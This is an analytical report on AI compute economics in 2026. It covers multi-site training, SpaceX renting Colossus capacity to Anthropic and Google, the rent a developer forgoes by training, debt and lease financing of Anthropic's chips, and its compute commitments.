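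*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but since Llama 4 has trained on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings at once. The most demanding exchanges, such as those between chips that share the work of a single layer, stay within one zone of a building. Only the corrections and updated parameters of the different copies of the model travel between buildings. The chips can start sending the corrections for one layer while they are still calculating those for the next, so much of the delay does not slow the run. Only 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

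These buildings were fairly close together. Meta now wants to run training jobs on millions of chips, in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. Links over such distances may carry an eighth or less of the data the chips could send, with delays of up to several milliseconds. Li and colleagues tested different ways of dividing the work on real clusters and in simulations. The best arrangement was up to 65% faster than Meta's usual one, so methods that suit neighboring buildings may need major changes for distant ones.

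Microsoft is trying to solve the problem with faster links. Nadella told Patel that the company could combine its sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin for one training job. Lockwood quotes Guthrie as saying that the network between Microsoft's data centers supports up to 400 terabits a second. If a run used all of that capacity, 800 gigabytes of corrections would take 16 milliseconds to send, plus the time light needs to cover the distance. At 5 gigabits a second, they would take 21 minutes.

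A developer with slow links between sites can have the sites communicate less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that divides a run into "islands" of chips. Each island trains without waiting for the others, and the islands exchange corrections in the background. The team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with this method, against 64.4% with ordinary training.

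A run of this kind matters for sharing because it can continue after losing some of its chips. The team deliberately shut down whole islands, and the rest kept training while they were gone. Douillard presents this mainly as protection against broken hardware, but a developer could presumably use an island to serve customers during the day and return it to training at night. That would remove much of the disadvantage of a synchronized run. The islands can also contain chips of different generations. The main doubt is whether the method works for the largest models, which have far more than 12 billion parameters.

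The evidence on reinforcement learning across scattered chips is mostly indirect. Microsoft's account of Fairwater lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the jobs its network can assign to different sites, but it describes a design and gives no measurements of how well it works.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a much larger distributed pretraining run is technically feasible, using 10 gigawatts at sites near 23 existing gas power plants connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training on volunteers' computers over ordinary internet connections is growing about twentyfold a year, but that its developers are still unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

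The largest sites already hold a substantial part of a developer's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents, or 44% as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably shares the site with Microsoft, and OpenAI's fleet has grown since then. If that fleet has doubled, the whole site would equal 22% of it. Earlier training runs used similar shares. Llama 4 used roughly 15% of Meta's AI computing, and GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's fleet.

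Staying within one site would gradually reduce that share. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If both rates continued, the largest site's share of such a fleet would fall by about 40% in two years.

When several sites are joined together, the network no longer has to be the main limit on the size of a training run. If OpenAI had stopped every experiment in 2025 but kept the chips serving customers in place, a single run could have used about half of its computing power, provided the remaining chips were suitable and connected well enough. Using a larger share would have meant turning away paying customers.

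## Renting capacity out and the rent that training gives up

Outsiders usually find it hard to estimate how much a developer loses by turning a customer away. The estimate is easier when the customer rents whole chips, because the contract states a price. One such contract, between SpaceX and Anthropic, is unusually well documented because both companies described it to investors while preparing to list their shares in 2026.

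### The Colossus contract

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a group of data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its AI model Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Three months later, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, the older site, to Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025.

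SpaceX gave the terms in its May 20 prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The rent also covered some capacity at Colossus 2, the newer site, where SpaceX was training Grok 5.

The terms have changed a good deal since then. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each company disclosed:

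| Date in 2026 | Capacity | Rent | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, Anthropic's announcement | Colossus 1, with over 220,000 chips and over 300 megawatts | Not given | Not given |
| June 12, SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 chips at both sites | $1.25 billion a month | 90 days, after the first three months |
| October 26, Anthropic's prospectus | Not given | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything; up to $120.5 billion in all | 90 days, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

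Anthropic expected the last of the capacity in December. If the price per chip has not changed, it will then be renting two and a half times as much computing as in June.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that this lets SpaceX take chips back if it suddenly needs them for Grok. But under the October terms neither side can give notice before January, so SpaceX can't recover any of these chips before April 2027 unless Anthropic agrees. A developer that rents out part of its fleet has to plan its next training run around such dates.

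Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (Tesla North, 2026). Either side can give 90 days' notice after the end of 2026, according to the Dallas Express, and Google described the arrangement as a short-term bridge. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted more. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

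These rents have changed SpaceX's AI business. Its AI division had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter before the rentals began, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. About $5 billion of the third-quarter revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If that is correct, about two thirds of the division's revenue came from a competitor.

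SpaceX can spend that money on Grok, so renting out chips can enlarge the training budget even though it can also take machines away from training. But SpaceX's capital spending that quarter, on rockets and satellites as well as data centers, was $19.6 billion, almost four times what Anthropic paid.

### Whether Colossus 1 was idle

If SpaceX had no use for Colossus 1, it gave up very little by renting it out, and a training run there would have been almost free. Several accounts suggest that this was the case. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, reports that SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data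 centers.

Neither account shows how much work the chips were doing. "Unused" could mean that they were switched off, or only that SpaceX expected to need them less once Colossus 2 was running. Reports of low utilization would not settle the question either, because chips can run a badly optimized job day and night and still have low utilization. Their owner would have to stop that job to rent them out.

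The connection problems would have mattered most for a run across several sites. SpaceX could still have used Colossus 1 by itself for experiments, a smaller run, or serving Grok's users. Anthropic wanted the site for inference, according to its compute chief, Tom Brown, cited in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Inference doesn't need a fast link to another data center. So the most likely explanation is that Colossus 1 still had value to SpaceX but was worth more to Anthropic.

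### What 100 days on Colossus 1 would cost

Suppose SpaceX wants to use Colossus 1 for a training run of 100 days, or 2,400 hours. If the site would otherwise stand idle, the main added cost is electricity. At 300 megawatts and $70 per megawatt-hour, that is

300 × 2,400 × $70 = $50 million

If Anthropic would otherwise rent the site, SpaceX gives up the rent. At $15 billion a year, 100 days come to

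$15 billion × (100 ÷ 365) = $4.1 billion

Electricity is not an extra cost in this case, because the chips would draw about as much power if Anthropic were using them. The same run on the same machines costs about 80 times as much when someone is waiting to rent them as when no one is.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the $15 billion a year also pays for part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 of the 325,000 chips in SpaceX's June description, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2. Most chips there are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100. If each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, roughly the ratio of the rated speeds, the Colossus 2 portion adds about 260,000 H100-equivalents to the 300,000 at Colossus 1. A little over half of the rent then pays for Colossus 1, and 100 days there cost $2.2 billion.

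The run takes 300,000 × 2,400 = 720 million H100-equivalent hours, so each of these figures implies an hourly price:

| What would otherwise happen to the chips | Price per H100-equivalent hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | $0.07 | $50 million |
| A tenant pays the one-year H100 rate of March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic pays its June rent, divided between both sites | $3.04 | $2.2 billion |
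| Anthropic pays its June rent for Colossus 1 alone | $5.71 | $4.1 billion |

In May, Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying nearly two and a half times the ordinary rate. Spread across both sites, the rent is about 30% above that rate, though this figure depends on a guess about which chips Anthropic gets at Colossus 2.

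A premium of that size is plausible. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge more because its data centers were already running and customers needed computing immediately. Short rentals also usually cost more than long ones. But it was SpaceX that wanted the short notice period, and a provider that keeps the right to take its chips back would normally have to accept a lower rent.

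Google pays even more per chip, about $11.50 an hour compared with $5.27 for Anthropic in June. Differences between the chips may explain some of the gap. If all of Google's chips are Blackwells, it pays about $4.60 per H100-equivalent hour, about 50% more than Anthropic.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* makes renting look even more profitable. It uses a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first Colossus 2 clusters, which SpaceX had removed from a draft of its prospectus, to calculate that Anthropic's rent would repay the infrastructure's cost in under a month. That cost almost certainly leaves out the chips. Epoch AI's figure for a complete data center, about $38 million per megawatt, is 14 times as high. At $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the hardware in Colossus 1 alone would cost $12 billion, or nearly ten months of the whole rent. That would still be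 a quick return on equipment that can last six years. Spread over three years, the $12 billion comes to $1.1 billion for the 100 days, about half the rent SpaceX would give up.

### The general rule

The calculation for Colossus 1 applies to any fleet. A run on chips that nobody else wants costs little more than their electricity. A run on chips that somebody would rent costs at least the rent. Most real runs probably use some of each, and then

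cost per chip-hour = (1 − s) × electricity + s × rent

where s is the share of the chips that would otherwise have a tenant. For Colossus 1, with electricity at $0.07 and rent at $3.04, an s of only 10% brings the cost of the run to about $260 million, five times what it would cost on entirely idle chips. Training therefore stops being nearly free well before the fleet is full.

The rent given up is the minimum cost of a training run, because the owner might earn more from serving its customers than from renting to a tenant. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.28 billion, or almost $7 for each dollar of that spending. If Anthropic moved chips from customers to training and lost revenue at that rate, a run would cost several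 times the rental price.

Anthropic would usually lose less than the full customer revenue from the chips it moved to training. Some customers would wait for a quieter hour, and subscribers who reach a usage limit have already paid their monthly fee. Anthropic could also rent replacement chips, and their price limits what the run costs. As an invented example, if a chip earns $14 an hour from customers and a replacement rents for $4, using the chip for training costs $4 an hour when the replacement is available immediately. If the replacement takes three months to arrive, the cost is $14 an hour until then.

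A run can also displace other research, which has no market price. When OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, nearly three quarters of its computing went to research, so the run probably took more chips from experiments than from customers. But OpenAI was paying around $2 an hour per chip for these experiments, so it presumably thought most of them were worth at least that much. By this reasoning, GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI close to the rental estimate of a little under $400 million, even if no customer had to wait. The electricity alone would have cost about $20 million.

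The rule excludes money that an owner has already spent. SpaceX had paid for Colossus 1 before it found a tenant, so the purchase price no longer affected the cost of using the site for one more run. The price mattered a great deal when SpaceX was deciding whether to build. A developer that plans a series of large runs has to cover the cost of the hardware eventually, even if each run looks cheap at the time.

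### Spare and scarce chips from 2023 to 2026

A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023, a little over $2 in 2024 and $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. An H100 uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Even at the lowest price, an owner that could find a tenant gave up rent worth about 17 times the cost of the electricity by training instead. The market as a whole never came close to having spare chips in these years.

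The fall in rents up to 2025 may not have been the start of a glut, because competition from newer chips could account for all of it. At the 28% annual decline in Cottier and colleagues' formula, that competition alone would have brought a rent of $3 in mid-2023 down to about $1.40 by October 2025, and the actual rent was higher.

Chip rents rose in 2026 even though the chips were getting older, and better technology can't explain the increase. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, since both were adding computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

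Usage limits are another sign of scarcity, because they suggest that a company has more demand than it can serve at its current prices. Anthropic capped its customers' usage at busy times. According to the website devtake, it doubled the limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, once it had chips from Colossus. The website's dates are doubtful, since it places the increase in the first quarter of 2026, before either company had announced the deal. If the chips did make the increase possible, they served demand that Anthropic had been unable to meet, and using them for training would have kept the old limits in place.

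The best evidence is the $5 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic bought at a premium in the third quarter. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount in the same quarter from the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, so most of the $5 billion may be the Colossus rent. Anthropic was spending heavily on research at the same time. It could have avoided some of the expensive rentals by doing less training, so each chip-hour it kept for training cost it about the short-term price.

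SpaceX also thought that chips were scarce. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it told the SEC, the US market regulator, in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on the Anthropic agreements and so it didn't have to publish them. But the Google contract, signed four days later, supports the claim.

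Some owners may have had spare chips even when the average rent was high, because finding a tenant for a whole data center takes time and an owner may not want to supply its competitors. Grok had lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in revenue, so SpaceX was more likely than those companies to have chips to spare. This complicates the claim that shared fleets made training cheap. Customers bring in money for training but also keep the chips busy, so a company with few customers may have idle chips but has to find most of the money elsewhere. SpaceX raised money by renting its chips to a company whose own chips were busy serving customers.

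Rents could fall again. Sridhar Tayur, who studies operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that the tenants could use the 90-day clause to leave if cheaper computing became available. A training run on the same chips would then cost SpaceX much less in forgone rent, but SpaceX would also have less rental income to spend on it.

### Owners with other businesses

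Google and Meta had large uses for AI chips before they had chatbots, and they still have those uses. About half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini for business customers. The other half serves DeepMind and the rest of the company, including systems that recommend content.

DeepMind's share therefore depends on two amounts that Google doesn't publish. If c is the percentage of Google's AI computing that runs Gemini for cloud customers, and n is the percentage that other parts of the company use, then

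DeepMind's share = 50 + c − n

Epoch AI arrives at 46% by guessing that n is a little larger than c. If the two were equal, DeepMind would have half.

According to outside estimates, Meta divided its fleet about equally in mid-2025 between advanced AI models and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. The Instagram feed runs on large models of the same general type as a chatbot, so it needs similar chips. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the company's new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI thinks the division may have shifted toward the laboratory since then.

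These other businesses make it less risky to buy chips for a laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company is considering a $10 billion cluster for a training program and has an even chance of cancelling the program after buying the chips. A company that only develops AI models might recover $4 billion by selling or renting out the cluster. A company with a large advertising business might get $9 billion of value by using the chips to choose advertisements. Cancellation would therefore lose the developer $6 billion and the advertising company $1 billion, which makes their expected losses $3 billion and $500 million. The smaller expected loss lets the advertising company order more chips, and order them earlier, before it knows what its laboratory will need.

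If the program goes ahead, the positions are reversed, because the advertising company gives up $9 billion of value by training on the cluster and the developer gives up only $4 billion. A more valuable alternative use makes chips safer to buy but more expensive to use for training. For Google and Meta, having other uses mainly makes the decision to buy easier, and a forecaster who counts only that effect will underestimate what training costs them.

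The parent can reduce the loss by choosing which chips to move. A recommendation system probably gains a lot from its first hundred thousand chips and much less from the last hundred thousand, so Meta would move the ones that add least. It can also leave existing chips where they are and give its laboratory most of the new ones, which is easy while the fleet is growing quickly. The advertising business then gives up only the income that the new chips would have added.

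The rent a company gives up by training a model does not depend on what it charges its own laboratory. If Google gave DeepMind its chips free, DeepMind's accounts would show no cost, but Google would still lose the rent that cloud customers might have paid. Making its own chips at low cost does not reduce that lost rent either. Gemini Ultra's amortized cost was $30 million, against a rental estimate of about $191 million. If Google could have rented those chips to outsiders, the run cost it something closer to the higher figure, less the expense of finding and supporting the customers. Google could then have gained the benefit of its cheaper chips by renting them out, without training anything.

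In 2023 Google may not have been able to find tenants for that many chips. By 2026 it was short of chips, despite owning more than any other company. It agreed to pay SpaceX $11 billion a year for extra capacity while renting some of its own chips to Anthropic. Contracts with customers probably prevented it from taking chips back, and it could not build new data centers quickly. As long as Google is paying SpaceX's prices, each chip that DeepMind uses for training is one that Google could have used to rent less from SpaceX.

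Meta also signed large contracts in late 2025 to rent computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited reports that Meta was in talks to lease computing to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. With such an offer, Meta would have to weigh its laboratory's next training run against the rent Anthropic would pay, as well as against using the computing for its own advertising.

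## Paying for a fleet with leases and debt

Chips that other companies want to rent are expensive to train on, but they are also easier to borrow against. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and rent them out or sell them, whereas it can recover much less from a training run.

### What a lender can recover

Nobody knows before a training run how good the resulting model will be or how long it will stay ahead of its competitors. A lender who seized the model would need chips, engineers and customers to earn anything from it. Shareholders can accept the uncertainty because they share in the profits if the model succeeds, but a lender gets back only the loan and interest.

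Suppose a lender wants an average return of 5% on a one-year loan of $100, and the borrower has a 20% chance of failing to repay. If the loan pays for a training run and the model is worthless, the lender has to charge about 31% interest, because 0.8 × $131 is about $105. If the loan pays for chips that would still sell for $70, the lender can charge about 14%. If a reliable company promises to cover any loss, the lender can charge 5%. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's lenders did have both chips that could be resold and a reliable company's promise to cover losses.

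Lenders also want a source of repayment that lasts as long as the loan, and a 100-day training run can't support five years of rent. A developer can credibly promise five years of rent only if it expects to have work for the chips after the run ends, and customers who will pay for most of that work. Apollo, the investment company that led the lending for Anthropic's chips, lists "contracted cash flows" first among the attractions of AI computing (Apollo 2026). Apollo earns money from such loans, so it has an interest in promoting them. It describes the chips as being for both training and inference, and Anthropic owes the same rent however it divides them between the two.

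### The loans for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the racks of chips for five years.
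2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the $34.5 billion from investors. Its owners put in only about $800 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.
3. The company buys the racks as they arrive. The lenders pay in about 16 stages, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loans.
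5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom makes up any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit of $29 billion.

The separate company exists only for this deal, so the lenders know which racks and payments they have a claim on. Paying in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment the lenders could seize.

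| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing | Place in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Ahead of B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Ahead of B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom's backing accounts for at most the 2.75 percentage point difference in interest rates between A2 and B, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, as Epoch AI points out. Even the full difference has a modest effect on the rent. If Anthropic repaid A2 in five equal annual payments, it would pay $5.7 billion a year at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%. The backing probably had more effect on the size of the loan, by attracting cautious investors who would not have lent to Anthropic alone. Only 13% of the debt came from investors who lent without it.

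On the same assumption, the whole $34.5 billion costs Anthropic about $8.2 billion a year in rent. A 100-day run on all the racks would therefore account for $2.25 billion of that rent, before electricity and the building. Aschenbrenner objected that somebody has to pay for the whole cluster before a run can start. Here the lenders pay, but Anthropic has to promise rent for the other 1,725 days as well.

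Payments of $8.2 billion would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the November 2025 rate, but Apollo did not announce the deal until June 9, 2026. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payments would have taken about a sixth of it. Epoch AI notes that much of the program's financing came together in early 2026, before the steepest growth, but the chip loans are still weaker evidence of lending against future revenue than the comparison with November's revenue suggests.

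### Guarantees and credit from suppliers

Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for a 168-megawatt site at Abernathy to $5.7 billion for 430 megawatts at Meridian Arc. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

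At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as it receives each one, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion loan still costs 7.75%, two percentage points more than A2. Epoch AI suspects that lenders were charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support, which starts only when each lease starts.

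Suppliers give these guarantees to sell more chips. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call Broadcom's part in the deal risky. Its maximum loss is known, but nobody has published an estimate of what the racks would sell for. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, used TPUs would be cheap and Broadcom's sales would be falling too. Broadcom (2026) had $19.6 billion in cash in early May, less than the $29 billion it might owe, although its business was bringing in that much about every nine months.

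A guarantor that can afford one such deal may be unable to afford 20. In its joint announcement with the lenders, Broadcom (2026) describes the first gigawatt as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same proportion, its guarantees would total about $580 billion, or more than 15 years of its current cash flow. The amount at risk at any one time would be smaller, because each guarantee shrinks as the developer pays its rent. Even so, lenders would probably have to take much more of the risk themselves or find other guarantors.

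Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. That seems right for the next few gigawatts. For much larger fleets, it depends on lenders coming to trust developers' own promises to pay rent, which depends on developers paying on time for several years.

Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent postponed for three years at 9% becomes $1.31.

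*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. Amazon's money becomes available $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google can postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to that money when weak sales make it necessary.

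### Turning research chips over to customers

A developer may be able to protect itself against slower growth by keeping a lot of computing for research. A fast-growing developer wants about as much computing for research now as its customers will need next year, so it can lose money overall while making a profit on every answer. If growth slowed, it could switch some research chips to serving customers within weeks or months and use the extra income to pay its bills. On this argument, a developer can commit to a larger fleet than its current revenue supports.

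Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing, $6 billion to serve customers and $14 billion for research. Customers pay $2 for every dollar of computing used to serve them, so revenue is $12 billion and the developer loses $8 billion. If it moves $4 billion of research computing to customers and they buy all the extra capacity at the old price, revenue rises to $20 billion. The developer breaks even and still has $10 billion of research computing.

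That works only if customers want two thirds more than they are getting. If they don't, revenue stays at $12 billion and the transferred chips stand idle. If the developer has to cut its prices by 20% to sell the extra capacity, revenue is $16 billion and it still loses $4 billion. With a 40% cut, revenue is back at $12 billion. More generally, if sales volume rises by a fraction x and prices fall by a fraction d, revenue increases only when

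(1 + x) × (1 − d) > 1

Anthropic would have passed this test for much of 2026, when it was capping its customers' usage and paying extra for short-term computing. Pau reports in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* that demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company. Anthropic told investors it expected demand to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus.

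But a developer with unmet demand in a good year may not have any when it needs rescuing. Research capacity is good insurance if investors lose confidence while customers are still waiting, because the developer can move chips from research to serving those customers and survive. It is poor insurance if customers have left for a competitor's better model, because the developer has nobody to serve with the extra chips, and cutting research makes it harder to win them back. If the whole industry has overbuilt, the developer can't rent the chips out at a good price either.

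The protection is also temporary, since customers won't keep paying as much for models that have stopped improving. It would be enough only if the developer could also get out of orders for future capacity, perhaps by cancelling them two years ahead or delaying them one year ahead. Whether it can depends on its contracts.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier reports gave much lower totals, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the reports counted different things.

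| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported by KSL in September | Six partners, including agreements that Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 prospectus, reported by Forlini | $417 billion of purchases and $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity, but not $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 28 | No breakdown |
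| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment, reported by Rijo | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment, reported by EconoTimes | Purchases and leases |

The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, and just over $20 billion for AMD. By November the Google, Microsoft and SpaceX figures had risen by about $60 billion in total. The rest of the increase must come mostly from contracts the draft didn't include.

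Adding the Anthropic Direct rent to Forlini's range gives $667 billion to $692 billion. Adding $120.5 billion for SpaceX brings the total to $788 billion to $813 billion, which may be how Mowshowitz arrived at $800 billion. That sum is correct only if the $417 billion excludes SpaceX. Anthropic had left the total blank in October, so any figure from that week was someone's own calculation.

Anthropic's ability to leave varies greatly from contract to contract:

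| Commitment | Amount | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through July 2033 | $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon, through April 2036 | $110.0 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft, through May 2033 | $44.9 billion | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion in the draft | Only after a default |
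| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| More TPU capacity, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | No fixed sum; the cost depends on delivery, price and deployment |

The first four rows add up to $437 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives nearly the same figure. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, or 66% of the $671.5 billion it counts, and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic's draft prospectus put the proportion at about 80%, while the same $441.7 billion is only 49% of the November total. The November total includes more contracts, and some of those may be just as hard to leave, so the lower percentage doesn't mean Anthropic gained more freedom.

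The first three rows total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data center delays payment, while lower demand from customers does not.

### If revenue stops growing

Ordering capacity in advance helped Anthropic while its revenue was growing faster than its computing costs, but the same contracts would hurt it if revenue fell.

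Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A total of $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until then, customers would pay Anthropic $288 billion, leaving it $163 billion short before salaries and other costs. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October.

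Leaving SpaceX by mid-2027 would save about $70 billion, if the total includes the full SpaceX rent. Anthropic's cash would then cover the remaining $93 billion, but salaries and the cloud companies' share of sales could easily use up the rest of the cash. Anthropic could perhaps get through four years without growth, particularly with new money from its share sale. A lasting fall in revenue would be much harder to survive, and most of its customers can leave at any time.

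Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this danger in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said a developer with too little computing loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not have the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considered possible. But most of the commitments came later, in a year when revenue grew far faster than the company had expected. A forecast made after such a year may have a much higher 10th percentile.

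## How much shared use raises the largest affordable run

A developer with other work for its chips, such as Anthropic, can afford larger training runs than one without. How long that advantage lasts depends on how fast the runs are growing.

### How much time a lower price buys

Suppose a correction to the price or the budget multiplies the size of the affordable run by k, and the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. The date when runs become unaffordable then moves back by

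delay in years = log k ÷ log g

Lohn and Musser extrapolated a trend in which costs doubled every 3.4 months, so g is about 11.5. Cottier and colleagues measured a g of 2.4 for the amortized cost of real models.

| Correction (k) | Costs double every 3.4 months | Costs grow 2.4-fold a year | Costs grow 2.4-fold and the budget 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 months | 9.5 months | 2.0 years |
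| 3.5 | 6 months | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 11 months | 2.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 15 months | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |

The factor of 2 is the usual ratio between rental and amortized cost, and the factor of 3.5 is the 2019 forum post's allowance for shared hardware. The factor of 10 is Carey's guess about Google's internal costs, and the factor of 20 is the ratio between GPT-4's purchase cost and its amortized cost.

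On the CSET trend, none of these corrections changes the forecast much, and runs still become unaffordable within a few years. Halving the price moves the date when a run costs $13.25 billion from May to about September 2023, and a tenfold cut moves it to April 2024. The same cuts move the date when a run costs as much as annual US GDP from June 2026 to September 2026 and May 2027, respectively.

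The first two columns assume a fixed budget. If the budget also grows, by a factor of b each year, a run catches up with it more slowly, and the same correction buys more time:

delay in years = log k ÷ log (g ÷ b)

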